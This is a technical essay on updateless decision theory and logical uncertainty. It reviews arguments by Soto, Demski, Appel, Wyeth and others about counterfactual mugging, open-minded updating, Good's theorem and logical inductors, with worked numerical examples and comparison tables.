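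Open-mindedness is still a form of updatelessness. Suppose Alice decides that she should have given "crazy" a prior probability of only 0.05. A normal predictor would have foreseen her daring and swerved, so when Alice sees that this one has not swerved, she can infer that it is crazy. An agent who conditioned on that observation would swerve. Alice still uses the 0.05 prior, which gives daring a value of −0.5, so she dares even though she can see that she will crash.

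A normal predictor can also exploit an open-minded Alice. It dares, knowing that the surprise will make her think of crazy predictors and swerve, so she gets −1 where a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues define a variant that keeps the old policy whenever a change would allow this, but they prefer the exploitable version, with good reason. At a prior of 0.5, Alice scores 4 points lower on average with the variant.

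Alice's credences can be coherent both before and after she rebuilds her prior, but she does not rebuild it by conditioning, which only redistributes probability among possibilities she already had. One proposed replacement, *reverse Bayesianism*, keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities fixed. For example, someone who thought rain twice as likely as snow would still think so after first thinking of hail. The philosophers Mahtani, Steele and Stefánsson object that a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones.

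Macé and colleagues left priors over mathematics for later work and suggested Pettigrew's account of logical learning as a framework for it. They also wanted agents to reopen their commitments if they discovered a better principle for setting priors. They thought this might matter most for mathematical beliefs, though they were not sure any such principles exist.

### Soto's trade-off

An open-minded agent still has to decide which information may change its plans. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto (2024) argued that no general rule can settle this. An agent that lets its action depend on a piece of information can respond well to it, but others who foresee the response can exploit the agent. Ignoring the information preserves its bargaining position but gives up that benefit.

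Others could still exploit an agent that learned everything and then decided what to use, because that decision would depend on everything the agent had learned. If the agent instead decides in advance what it will use, it has to rely on its early beliefs to do so.

The trade-off applies to an agent's own reasoning as well as to what it observes. A driver who works out that her opponent will dare has a reason to swerve, so she may prefer to commit before she works it out. Suppose each of two drivers thinks that if she commits first, there is a 95 percent chance that the other will notice and swerve, and that if she waits, the other will commit and she will have to swerve. With Alice's payoffs, committing is worth −0.5 and waiting is worth −1, so both drivers commit and each gets −10.

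In the comments under *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it can learn anything and still react as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but replied that past selves with different priors will want different reactions. Updatelessness does not align those priors, so two agents can each follow the policy that is best under its own prior and still reach an outcome that is bad for both.

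Another commenter proposed that agents should update on computations but not on observations. Such an agent would pay Omega over a coin toss but not over a digit of pi that it had computed, so it would miss some profitable bargains. But the agent with the baseless credence of 0.9 that the digit was odd would no longer hand over $900 once it had computed the digit. The commenter accepted the missed bargains so that agents would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly.

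Soto had two objections. He doubted that anyone can draw a sharp line between computation and observation, and cited the philosopher W. V. Quine's argument against a similar distinction. This does not seem to be a serious problem in practice, since an agent can usually tell the results of its own calculations from what its sensors report. His other objection was that some agents would still commit before doing the relevant mathematics, and would gain from it. This objection is strong in Chicken, because an agent that always updates on its computations will swerve for any opponent that it can prove will dare, and an opponent who knows this has good reason to become provably stubborn.

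Soto regarded open-minded updatelessness as a search for partial commitments that look good by the agent's current judgment, and did not think it escaped the trade-off. A defender replied that if an agent has a specific reason to think that staying open-minded will hurt it, the open-minded standard itself can justify stopping. If it has no such reason, a belief that open-mindedness is harmful would be arbitrary. Open-mindedness is therefore a reasonable default, though it does not protect Alice from a normal predictor that dares in order to change her mind.

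### The same coin every week

Abram Demski defended open-mindedness on different grounds. His *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2024) begins with a variant of counterfactual mugging in which Omega returns every week to ask for $100 because the same coin toss landed tails. Had it landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 each week instead. After 100 weeks, the agent has handed over $10,000. By its prior, the policy of paying for those 100 weeks is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $10,000, or $495,000, so it never stops. Demski suspected that many readers would feel foolish by then. For those who did not, he replaced the coin with the same binary digit of pi every week.

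He thought the example pointed to a conflict between updatelessness and learning. People who discuss counterfactual mugging assume that the agent's prior matches the story, but a real agent has to learn which game it is playing, so it needs a broad prior that includes many strange worlds. Suppose its prior gives probability one half to Earth and one half to Lizard World, where lizards reward agents whose policy is to update in the ordinary way. On Earth, the policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950. If the lizards offer more than that for a policy of refusing, an updateless agent refuses Omega on Earth, even when it is certain it is on Earth.

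One commenter replied that ordinary Bayesians have the same problem, since an agent might never eat apples because its prior includes a god who rewards this after death. Demski answered that an ordinary Bayesian can at least lower the probability of such a god based on evidence, whereas an updateless agent's verdict on Lizard World depends only on the prior. Another commenter suggested that for every lizard there may be an anti-lizard who rewards the opposite. Demski conceded that he had overstated his case, but he still expected imaginary worlds to change many decisions.

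He offered a condition called *Eventual Learning*. At time *t*, the agent acts updatelessly using the beliefs it had at an earlier stage *f*(*t*), and *f*(*t*) grows without limit. Suppose that in week *t* its working beliefs are those it had after week *t*/10, rounded down. It pays Omega for nine weeks, while its working beliefs do not yet include the result of the coin toss. In the tenth week they do, and it stops, having lost $900. By the original prior, this policy was worth 0.5 × $90,000 − 0.5 × $900, or $44,550. If Omega tossed a new coin every week, the agent would go on paying, because its working beliefs would not yet include the latest toss. With this delay, a mathematical mistake, such as a bad guess about a digit of pi, stops mattering once the working beliefs include the calculation.

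Demski did not insist on Eventual Learning as a rule of rationality, and it violates strict updatelessness. He also described a condition that would preserve updatelessness, under which the agent's decisions must eventually be best according to its beliefs at every stage, including its original prior. Meeting this condition requires a prior broad enough to learn from but free of Lizard Worlds, and he left open whether anyone can construct one.

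The comment thread under the essay gives a clearer example of failed learning. An agent does not know whether it ought to value puppies or rainbows, and gives each hypothesis a probability of one half. It will later see conclusive evidence about which is correct. Filling its world with puppies is worth 90 if it ought to value puppies, and filling it with rainbows is worth 100 if it ought to value rainbows. The agent's best policy depends on whether each hypothesis assigns value only within the world where that hypothesis is true or also within the other one. Demski calls hypotheses that assign value in both worlds *nosy neighbours*.

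| Policy | Value only within its own world | Value within both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make whatever the evidence favours | 95 | 95 |

An updateless agent follows the evidence in the middle column, as an ordinary Bayesian would, but in the right-hand column it makes rainbows even after learning that only puppies matter. Another participant doubted that nosy hypotheses make sense. Demski replied that a broad prior will contain a lot of nonsense, which is why an agent should be able to learn to reject it.

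He also sketched a way to limit how much one branch can take from another, by treating them as parties to a bargain. Suppose Omega will visit the agent five times about the same coin toss, and the agent starts with $500. One standard bargaining solution maximises the product of what the two parties end up with.

| Times the agent pays | Wealth after heads | Wealth after tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
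| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

Paying twice is best. But this is weak evidence for bargaining, because an ordinary updateless agent would also pay twice if it valued money logarithmically, so that each doubling of its wealth was worth the same amount. Maximising the product of the two amounts is equivalent to maximising the average of their logarithms. If the agent started with a million dollars, it would pay all five times whether it was bargaining or valuing money logarithmically. Demski called the analysis a toy and noted that the agent in the tails branch has no reason to join the bargain.

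Demski's best argument concerns doubt about the prior itself. Suppose people build an updateless AI system and want it to use the human prior, but have only narrowed this down to two candidates, one of which would lead to disaster. They would surely want the system to find out which candidate is right and drop the other, rather than keep compromising between them. Demski argued that people are in the same position about their own priors. The usual argument for updatelessness assumes that the prior is the right one to plan with, and an agent can have good reason to doubt that. He concluded that some condition must separate the facts an agent should update on from those it should not, but he did not claim to have found it.

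Soto commented that Demski was trying to have his cake and eat it. Demski answered that with several cakes one can eat some and keep others, as an agent does if it pays Omega for nine weeks and then stops. Soto replied that the choice is just as stark for any one cake. Both are right, because a delay spreads the trade-off over many decisions, but someone still has to choose how long the delay is.

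### Whose beliefs should count

In *UDT1.01*, Alex Appel, writing as Diffractor (2024), tried to give bounded agents a more precise rule, a version of updatelessness that a computer might one day run. The opening post illustrates how hard it is to choose a whole policy at the start. With two possible observations, two actions and only ten time steps, the agent might have to act in any of 1,023 situations, so it has 2<sup>1,023</sup> policies to choose from, or about 10<sup>308</sup>.

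The agent also needs a prior that predicts how the world will respond to each of those policies. Appel objected that this hides an enormous amount of knowledge in the prior without explaining how the agent got it. No learning method could supply that knowledge in general, because for any policy there is a possible world that rewards only that policy and punishes all the others. Appel therefore gave up on guarantees for every possible world and looked for a method that improves its policy step by step in worlds with more structure.

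The fourth post, *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, discusses when an agent's earlier self should defer to its later selves. An early self cannot plan a response to everything its later selves will work out. Later selves also usually choose better because they know more, which is the reasoning behind Good's theorem on free information. Appel thought a logical inductor would come to accept this reasoning. But it assumes that delaying a decision does not make the chosen action worth less. This assumption fails if the agent can predict that its later estimates will be wrong. It also fails against an opponent who can see an early commitment but is not clever enough to predict a later choice.

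Appel's algorithm adds up several kinds of effect that a decision may have, and estimates each one using a different self's beliefs.

| Effect of the decision | Whose beliefs estimate it |
|---|---|
| On the future | The present self's |
| On the past, because someone predicted the decision | Those of the past self who expected the decision to affect her |
| On a branch that did not happen | Those of the latest self who did not yet know which branch would happen |

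A further term corrects for the special power of early commitments. Selves later than the one in the table already know the outcome and no longer care about the branches that did not happen, while earlier selves would have preferred to wait and decide with more information.

Under the rule in the table's last row, the agent pays in Omega's game about whether the 50-digit number N is prime. The latest self who had not tested N valued paying at $76, and she already knew that primes are rare and that N is odd. She was not relying on the naive credence of one half, so the rule avoids the worst early mistakes. The rule is less helpful when an answer emerges gradually. If a partial test has reduced the chance that N is prime to 1 in 200, paying is worth −$49.50 to a self who still does not know the answer for certain, so the agent drops the commitment before the computation has finished.

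The estimates are added together, so no promise is absolute. In Appel's example, a commitment strong enough to hold when one life is at stake may not hold when the whole world is at stake. This is milder than strict updatelessness, which forbids a later self from breaking a promise on the grounds that the consequences are larger than she once thought.

Appel also reduced how much information an agent has to store. An early self need not know exactly how an action in one situation affects every other situation. It may be enough to know, for example, that keeping secrets tends to work out well overall. In the ten-step example, this reduces the number of estimates from about two million to about two thousand. That number still grows exponentially with the number of steps, and Appel did not know a principled way to group similar situations.

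The project remains unfinished. Appel had not managed to connect a logical inductor to the algorithm, so it does not yet handle mathematical uncertainty. In December 2025 the sequence had five of its ten planned posts and was missing the eighth, which was to contain the full algorithm.

### Wyeth's argument

Where Demski and Appel wanted to repair updatelessness, Wyeth questioned the ideal behind it. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* came out of a week of conversations with updateless decision theorists at a conference. Its argument can be set out as follows:

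1. Coherence is a good standard for beliefs that have had enough thought. If an agent works on a problem for long enough, its beliefs ought to settle into something consistent.
2. A prior comes before that work. Unless it captures something about reality, it is just a set of mistaken beliefs.
3. Ordinary learning usually corrects such mistakes, and agents with different but reasonable priors tend to end up agreeing.
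4. An updateless agent keeps acting on what was best by its prior, so learning no longer corrects its behaviour.
5. If the agent is updateless about mathematics too, it may "follow a stupid strategy forever" because it was once wrong about a calculation.

Wyeth concluded that this much consistency hinders learning. He wrote that he would not build a robot that way or act that way himself.

The third premise is rightly hedged, because an ordinary Bayesian whose prior keeps her from ever trying an option may never find out that the option was good. But the premise only has to hold often enough that removing the correction makes things worse.

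The fourth premise is too broad, because an updateless agent does respond to evidence when that is the best policy by its prior. Suppose the agent that starts with a credence of 0.9 that a digit is odd can bet on the parity after computing it. Even by that bad prior, the best policy is to bet on whatever the calculation shows, so the early mistake does no harm. The mistake hurts the agent when someone rewards or punishes it for what it would have done had the digit been different, as in Omega's game with the $900 payment. If Omega plays that game every week with the same even digit, the agent loses $900 every week, because it values each payment at +$90 by its prior.

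So the fifth premise holds for bargains that span several branches. How much this matters depends on how common those bargains are and how much an agent's prior exaggerates them. The lizards are worrying because a broad prior can make an agent act as if it were always in such a bargain.

Wyeth also asked how early the binding beliefs should be fixed, and found that updateless theorists disagreed. The strictest answer is before the agent exists, since someone may have inspected its design before deciding whether to build it. An agent choosing from that position would know nothing about the universe except what it could work out by pure reason. A milder answer is shortly after its creation, once it knows some basic facts. But then the agent could make its commitments at that moment, unless it lacks the time to think of them all. Wyeth took this to show that updateless decision theory is really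 about limited computation, because it lets an agent honour commitments it would have made if it could have thought faster.

### Two ways out

One remedy he considered is a prior that makes nearly all commitments look bad until the agent becomes clever. He did not know of such a prior but would have been glad to see one.

The other is to give up updatelessness and start from evidential decision theory (EDT). Wyeth's agent would use everything it knows at the time to judge whole policies by what adopting them is evidence for, then bind itself to the best one. Members of the LessWrong community call the result *Son of EDT*, meaning whatever an EDT agent would choose to become.

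Son of EDT differs from an updateless agent mainly in when it commits. If it hears about Omega's coin before the toss, it arranges to pay. If it first hears about the game after seeing tails, it refuses and loses a benefit that the updateless agent would get. The same timing protects it in mathematical games, because if it computes the digit before anyone describes the $900 game, it has made no commitment and keeps its money. Wyeth thought it reasonable to ask an agent to succeed only at problems it could have anticipated.

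He acknowledged that this approach has faults. An agent that can rewrite itself might do so as soon as it is created, when it knows almost nothing, and lock in the same kind of mistake as an updateless agent. He hoped that the agent would have to do a lot of mathematics before concluding that it should change itself, and would by then have learned enough to avoid the mistake, but this depends on how its builders design it. He also noted that giving a new agent the tools to modify itself is dangerous under any decision theory, unless someone can undo the changes and restart it.

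Son of EDT is also untidy. Evidential agents do not generally choose successors that reason as they do, so a long series of modifications could end in a policy that nobody can understand. Wyeth called the scheme "highly heuristic and ramshackle", but argued that people who debate decision theory already do something similar, since they use all they know about the actual world to ask which policy would make the best agent.

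### One agent or two

A commenter replied that Wyeth had misdescribed the agent. In standard updateless theory, the only agent is an abstract one that knows almost nothing and chooses the policy. Whatever later hands over the money is an automaton carrying out instructions. The commenter preferred to treat the two as separate agents, perhaps with different preferences. The present, well-informed agent would then decide when to take advice from the ignorant one, which has the advantage of considering all the branches evenly.

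This would answer much of Wyeth's objection. An agent that had computed the digit could see that the ignorant chooser's credence of 0.9 was baseless and decline its advice. But the proposal faces Soto's trade-off again, because an agent that may decline advice whenever it knows better can also refuse to pay Omega after tails. Wyeth replied that Scott Garrabrant had described updatelessness in similar terms, but none of the formal or half-formal versions he knew of worked this way. The commenter agreed that no satisfactory version existed yet.

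Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, challenged Wyeth's dismissal of one motive for it but did not defend the theory as a whole. The motive is the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematical structure exists. If that is true, the branch in which Omega's coin landed heads may be as real as the one in which it landed tails, and an agent that pays is helping someone who exists.

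Dai argued that the hypothesis deserves weight because it is simple. A program that generates every possible world can be shorter than one that generates only ours, just as it takes less to describe "all the 20-digit numbers" than to write out one of them. Wyeth answered that this does not give a simpler explanation of what we see, because we would still have to specify where we are in the collection. In the number example, picking one number from the full list takes another 20 digits.

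Dai also asked why the constants of physics seem to be finely tuned for life if there is only one universe. Wyeth doubted that physicists know enough about very different universes to rule out life in them. He put the chance that something like the mathematical multiverse exists at about one third, and was fairly confident that a superintelligent reasoner would see the idea as a mistake. Dai thought the hypothesis was too probable to ignore without an actual argument against it. By the end, Wyeth said his intuitions had moved a little in Dai's direction.

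Even if Dai is right, the multiverse supports updatelessness only about events like coin flips, not about mathematics. A digit of pi, unlike a coin flip, has the same value in every world, so if the digit is even, no world contains an agent who receives Omega's money because it was odd. The multiverse therefore gives an agent no reason to keep acting on an early mistake about mathematics, which was the part of the theory that troubled Wyeth most.

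### Coherence or the refusal to update

Wyeth aimed his argument at consistency, which can mean several things. In the strict sense, coherence concerns an agent's credences at a single moment. Suppose two agents have the same coherent credences about a digit and the output of a program that computes it, including the baseless 0.9. One conditions on the output and acts on its updated credences. The other also learns the output but follows the policy that was best according to its prior. Only the second agent pays the $900. Both agents' credences are coherent throughout, so coherence cannot explain why only one of them loses.

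Consistency over time does not require an agent to pay, either. Commenters under *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* discussed what philosophers call *sophisticated choice*, in which an agent predicts its own later decisions and plans around them. Before Omega's toss, a sophisticated agent that cannot bind itself foresees that it will refuse to pay after tails, and it does refuse. Because it follows its plan, it is consistent over time in the standard sense. Wei Dai pointed out that it would still turn itself into an agent that pays if it could. A consistency requirement rules this out only if it demands that an agent never want to replace its own way of deciding.

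Updateless decision theory is motivated by the demand that an agent leave its own decision procedure alone, but nobody has shown that updateless agents meet this demand. Demski noted that no theorem guarantees it, and he expected an updateless agent with a broad prior to rewrite itself because of its ignorance. A commenter thought the general claim that updateless agents would leave their procedure alone was probably false.

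In *Plans, Learning, and Deferring*, the philosopher Sophie Horowitz (2025) draws a related distinction about conditioning. She argues that conditioning looks bad when we assess plans in the way that comes naturally, but that being disposed to condition is good. If so, it matters whether one is judging a plan or a disposition. Updateless theorists judge an agent by the plan that looked best in advance, while Wyeth's remark about the robot concerns the dispositions a sensible person would build into it.

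Coherence matters in the mathematical case, but this helps Wyeth's opponents less than one might expect. A fully coherent reasoner who was certain of the axioms of arithmetic would give the digit's true parity a credence of 1 from the start, so she could not lock in a mistake about it. The agent that keeps losing $900 has credences that are coherent only over a small set of sentences, or only by Hacking's standard, which allows any world the agent has not yet ruled out. The case for coherence in Wyeth's first premise leaves out these half-considered beliefs, and an agent that is updateless about mathematics goes on choosing by them permanently.

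An agent can therefore accept Wyeth's argument and keep a single coherent distribution, as long as it conditions on the results of its computations and acts on the updated credences. It then has to forgo some bargains with those who can predict it, or commit to them in advance using what it knows at the time.

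## What each method lets a cautious agent believe and do

An agent that acts on its updated credences still has to choose between acting now and waiting for the next update. A small decision problem shows how cautious each theory allows the agent to be in that choice. The problem and the calculations below that use it are original.

### Commit now or compute first

Let S be a mathematical claim that is hard to check. An agent can commit herself to S now, which gains her 10 if S is true and loses her 10 if it is false. She can also pay 1 to compute S and commit only if it turns out to be true, or she can decline the offer. If *p* is her credence in S, the options have these values:

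| Option | Value | At *p* = 0.5 | At *p* = 0.8 | At *p* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit now | 20*p* − 10 | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| Pay 1 and compute S | 10*p* − 1 | 4 | 7 | 8.5 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Computing is the best option when *p* is between 0.1 and 0.9. It is not worth the fee above 0.9, where it is unlikely to save her from a loss, or below 0.1, where it is unlikely to show that she should commit.

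Suppose someone separately offers her the opposite commitment, which gains 10 if S is false and loses 10 if S is true. Her credence in not-S is 1 − *p*, so computing first is again best when *p* is between 0.1 and 0.9. If her credence in S is 0.8, she therefore waits on both offers, although she thinks S is probably true. If one computation can serve both offers, computing first gains her 9 for certain, so she commits at once only if her credence in S is above 0.95 or below 0.05.

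A coherent agent can therefore be cautious about both outcomes without thinking either one unlikely, because her caution comes entirely from distrust of her early beliefs.

This changes if she cannot compute. Committing to S is then worth 20*p* − 10 and committing to not-S is worth 10 − 20*p*, so no single distribution makes her strictly prefer to decline both, as with the tickets on D. A maxmin agent, who judges each option by its lowest expected value across several distributions, can still strictly prefer to decline both. If her credences in S range from 0.3 to 0.7, each commitment is worth −4 in the worst case.

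A coherent agent can also decline both commitments if the terms are worse than even. If each commitment gains 8 if right and loses 10 if wrong, committing to S has an expected value of 18*p* − 10, where *p* is her credence in S, and she declines both when *p* is between about 0.44 and 0.56.

The maxmin agent can be too cautious when computing is possible. With a range from 0.3 to 0.7, computing S is worth at least 2, so she computes it. With a range from 0.05 to 0.95, computing S is worth −0.5 in the worst case, so she neither commits nor computes. If she judges the mirror-image offer separately, she declines that too, although paying for both computations would have gained her 8 whether S was true or false.

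### Good's theorem

I. J. Good's 1967 theorem explains why computing is the best choice over such a wide range. Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer about a bettor who knows that the champion jockey will ride a horse called Eclipse, and also knows many other relevant facts. If a probability is a logical relation between a claim and some evidence, the probability based on the jockey alone is just as correct as the one based on everything the bettor knows. Ayer asked why the bettor should prefer the second. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) sets out Good's answer and traces its forerunners, which include an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Hosiasson and Savage's 1954 book.

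The proof compares choosing before a free observation with choosing after it:

1. For each act and each possible result of the observation, multiply the probability of the result by the expected utility of the act given that result.
2. An agent who chooses before the observation must take the same act whatever the result. She adds up each act's products and picks the act with the highest total.
3. An agent who chooses afterwards can take the best act for each result. Her expected utility is the sum of the highest products.
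4. She could still take the same act every time, so choosing afterwards can't have a lower expected utility.

At *p* = 0.8, committing has an expected value of 6, which combines 8 from the case where S is true and −2 from the case where it is false. Declining has an expected value of 0, so without the computation she does better to commit. With the computation, she can commit if S is true and decline if it is false, which raises her expected value to 8 before the fee. The computation is therefore worth 2, and paying the fee of 1 leaves her with 7, as in the table. The computation would be worth nothing only if the same act were best whatever the result.

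Real computations can have bugs. If the program gives the right answer 90 percent of the time, whether S is true or false, computing is worth 10*p* − 2, and the range of *p* in which she should compute shrinks to between 0.2 and 0.8. Sometimes an hour of work gives no definite answer and only makes a lemma look more plausible. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey devised a rule for such cases. Experience directly changes the agent's credence in one claim, and she adjusts her other credences to fit. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) proves that free information never has a negative expected value for an agent who updates by Jeffrey's rule.

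Whether a theory of logical uncertainty can use this argument depends on how its credences change. Sam Eisenstat's reasoner conditions on each theorem as nature announces it, so Good's proof applies directly to a free look at the next announcement. It applies less clearly to a computation she chooses herself. Suppose she has learned that S implies B. Her prior gives S and not-S a weight of 0.02 each and B and not-B a weight of 0.06 each, and no other sentences are relevant. Her credence in S is then about 0.31, because not-B might be drawn first and rule S out. But if she supposes that the next announcement will be either S or not-S, her credence in S is 0.5, because the two have equal weight. Computing whether S is true is worth 2.1 at the first credence and 4 at the second. Her prior doesn't determine which credence to use, because it models nature's announcements and not her decision to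 investigate S.

Garrabrant induction does not update by conditioning, but Garrabrant and colleagues proved a *self-trust* theorem that does much the same work. Roughly, on the supposition that its later credence in S will be above some number, a logical inductor's present credence in S is at least that number. Let C be 1 if the later credence is above 0.5 and 0 if it is not, let I be 1 if S is true and 0 if it is false, and write E for the inductor's present expectation. By the theorem, E(I × C) is at least about 0.5 × E(C). The policy of committing exactly when C is 1 is worth

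20 × E(I × C) − 10 × E(C),

which is therefore at least about zero. The same argument applied to not-S shows that the policy is also about as good as committing now, or better. By its present beliefs, then, the inductor has good reason to leave the decision to its later self, if waiting is free.

This holds only in the limit, over a series of similar decisions. Garrabrant and colleagues also had to replace the sharp threshold with a gradual one because of claims such as "my later credence in this claim will be below 0.5", which a later credence of exactly 0.5 would make false. Their algorithm also doesn't choose what to compute, so someone has to notice that S is worth checking and run the computation.

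### Confident mistakes

Caution fails if the agent is too confident to wait. Suppose her early credence in S is 0.99 and S is false. By her credence, committing has an expected value of 9.8 and computing first has only 8.9, so she commits and loses 10. She would have lost only 1 if she had computed first. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies to the value of computing as calculated from her own credences.

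If 99 percent of the claims to which she gives this credence are true, she is right not to compute, since checking every one would leave her worse off by an average of 0.9 per claim. But an early credence of 0.99 may be less reliable than that. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that if the fraction of truths among the claims a logical inductor prices near 0.99 converges, its limit is near 0.99. But they also proved that a logical inductor would still count as one if someone set all its prices to zero on the 23rd day. And no program can calculate, for every theorem, when its price will come within a chosen distance of 1.

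The modified Demski prior has the same weakness. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* proves that the prior is uniformly coherent, but the proof gives no way to calculate when the prior's credences become reliable.

While S is open, Eisenstat's prior caps the agent's credence in S at 1 minus the weight of not-S. If that weight is at least 0.1, the agent never has reason to skip the computation, but at most ten sentences can have a weight that large.

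### When looking does harm

Caution can also fail because other people react to it. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that Good's theorem requires *act-state independence*, meaning that the agent's actions must not change the probabilities of the states she is uncertain about. This condition can fail in games, and more information can then lower her expected utility.

Suppose a predictor pays a bonus of 5 to agents whose policy is to commit without computing. An agent with credence *p* in S then expects 20*p* − 5 from committing now, and computing is best only when *p* is between 0.1 and 0.4. At 0.5, she expects 5 from committing and 4 from computing. If the bonus is 10, committing is better than computing at every credence. She could still learn whether S is true by computing, but the predictor rewards a policy of not doing so. The game of Chicken has the same structure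 because it rewards the driver who commits first.

Information can harm a maxmin agent even when nobody is predicting her, because of dilation. In an extreme case described in *When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014), conditioning on an observation leaves her with no idea of a probability she had known exactly.

A half-finished computation could have this effect. Suppose the agent knows that S comes from a collection of claims of which 90 percent are true, so committing is worth 8. The computation then prints an intermediate bit, and she doesn't know how it relates to S. If she allows every possible relationship, committing is now worth −10 in the worst case, so seeing the free bit leads her to decline. She won't pay 1 to finish the computation either, because in the worst case S is false and she loses the fee.

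She can avoid this by choosing her policy before she sees the bit and keeping to it, as updateless agents do. The policy "commit whatever the bit is" is worth 8 under every distribution in her original set. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) proves more generally that free information can have a negative worst-case value if the agent has to act on it, but not if she can choose a policy that ignores it. The paper also cites Edward Schlee's finding that perfect information never has a negative value under a weak condition. A finished computation of S is perfect information about S, so the danger comes mainly from partial results.

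### What a prior that refuses would have to believe

In *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, Wyeth hoped for a prior that makes nearly all early commitments look bad until the agent is clever. Counterfactual mugging is a useful test of whether a coherent prior can do this. Omega asks for $100 on one result and would have paid $10,000 on the other. Let *q* be the agent's credence that Omega would really have paid, and suppose she gives each result a probability of one half. The policy of paying is worth

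0.5 × *q* × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 5,000*q* − 50,

which is positive once *q* is above 0.01. A prior that refuses therefore has to be at least 99 percent sure that the money would not have come. If Omega raises the prize to $1 million, it has to be at least 99.99 percent sure. To refuse every offer of this kind, the prior must lower its credence in payment at least as fast as the prize grows.

The agent could instead refuse because her prior is confident about the digit of pi that stands in for the coin. If she is certain that Omega pays when the digit is odd, she refuses when her credence in "odd" is below 1/101. But she is then nearly certain that the digit is even, so she would pay if Omega swapped the two results. No credence about the digit makes her refuse both offers, just as no credence in S makes her strictly reject both commitments in the first example. To refuse both offers, she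 has to doubt that Omega will pay.

This doubt is pessimism about content, and it is coherent. Eisenstat's prior can include it, because his construction works with any positive weights. If each sentence of the form "Omega would have paid" has a hundredth of its negation's weight, and no other sentence bears on it, the agent starts with a credence of 1/101 in it and refuses. Appel's *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* gives each sentence and its negation equal weight, so the pessimism would have to come from somewhere else.

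But being pessimistic only "until the agent is clever" is difficult, because the expected-credence rule doesn't let an agent be pessimistic now and confidently expect to drop her pessimism later. If *q* = 0.005 today, she can't expect learning to raise it on average, and she must assign a probability of at most 1 in 10 to its ever reaching 0.05. If Omega is in fact honest, good evidence will eventually persuade her, but her prior has to treat most such commitments as actually bad, so she will turn down genuine offers in the meantime.

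An agent with a less pessimistic prior can still be cautious if she has time to check. Suppose *q* is 0.5, and for $1 she can find out whether Omega would have paid without learning anything about the digit. Committing at once is worth $2,450. Checking first, and committing only if Omega is honest, is worth 0.5 × $4,950 − $1, or $2,474. Checking is best whenever *q* is between about 0.0002 and 0.98. If she also computes the digit and acts on the result, she loses the benefit of the bargain. So a coherent agent can prefer to wait until she knows whether Omega is honest, but in this game she won't prefer to wait until she knows the digit. Checking Omega first seems a more promising way to get Wyeth's result than a prior that distrusts everyone, though it fails if Omega deals only with people who commit without checking.

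### The methods compared

The column for Bayesian logical induction describes Eisenstat's prior, since Appel only conjectured most of the properties of his extension.

| | Modified Demski prior | Bayesian logical induction | Garrabrant induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence at each stage | No, because a run can contain contradictions that the search has not yet found | Yes, for "and", "or" and "not" | No |
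| Coherence in the limit | Yes | Yes, if nature announces every theorem | Yes |
| Type of update | Runs again with more axioms, more programs and longer checks | Conditions on each announcement | Trading |
| Guarantee on early beliefs | None | Credence in an open claim stays within limits set by the weights | None on any particular day |
| Pessimism about content | Possible | Possible, through the choice of weights | Possible, but traders remove it where they can profit |
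| Worst-case pessimism | No | No | No |
| Distrust of early beliefs | No proof that the approximations support it | Yes, by Good's theorem, while waiting for the next announcement | Yes, in the limit, by the self-trust theorem |

The ideal form of the modified Demski prior is certain of every theorem, so an agent who used it would never spend resources on computing anything. An agent who used one of the approximations could be uncertain about S, but nobody has proved that it would defer to its later credences in the way that Good's argument requires.

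Garrabrant induction can be badly incoherent early on. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a logical inductor that, on day 17, has a credence of 0.12 in "A and B" but only 0.01 in B. The usual formula would then give "A and B" a probability of 12 conditional on B, so they cap conditional probabilities at 1. With this cap, they proved that conditioning a logical inductor on new axioms produces another logical inductor. An agent can therefore combine trading with conditioning, but its credences on any particular day may still be incoherent.

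The entry on pessimism about content also has an exception, because pessimism about an action the agent never takes can last forever. If a logical inductor gives a low price to a whole series of true claims, a trader can profit by buying them and collecting when the proofs arrive. But in Garrabrant's example, the agent never takes the $10, so bets on what would happen if it did are always void, and no trader can profit from them.

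### Prices that sum to less than 1

Garrabrant induction's early prices can be incoherent, so it might seem to allow worst-case pessimism. If S and not-S are both priced at 0.3, an agent using these prices values each commitment at −4 and declines both, just like the maxmin agent.

But a trader can buy one share of each for 60 cents. Exactly one of them must be true, so the pair is worth $1. The trader doesn't have to know what S means or wait for it to be computed, because the definition of exploitation values holdings under every assignment of truth values consistent with what has been proved so far. If gaps of this size kept returning, the trader's profits would grow without limit at no risk, and the prices would not meet the definition of a logical inductor. For any series of claims that a fast program can list, the prices of the *n*-th claim and its negation must therefore sum to nearly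 $1 by day *n*, once *n* is large enough, even if the computations that would settle the claims take far longer.

The definition tolerates a limited number of mistakes. A trader who buys one pair a day gains only $400 from a gap of 40 cents on a thousand days. But nothing connects such a gap to how hard S is or how little anyone knows about it, and the gap is not a form of caution, because this kind of error can make the agent reckless as easily as careful. On another day both prices might be 0.7, and the agent would then accept both commitments, expecting to gain 4 from each, although together they are certain to gain her nothing.

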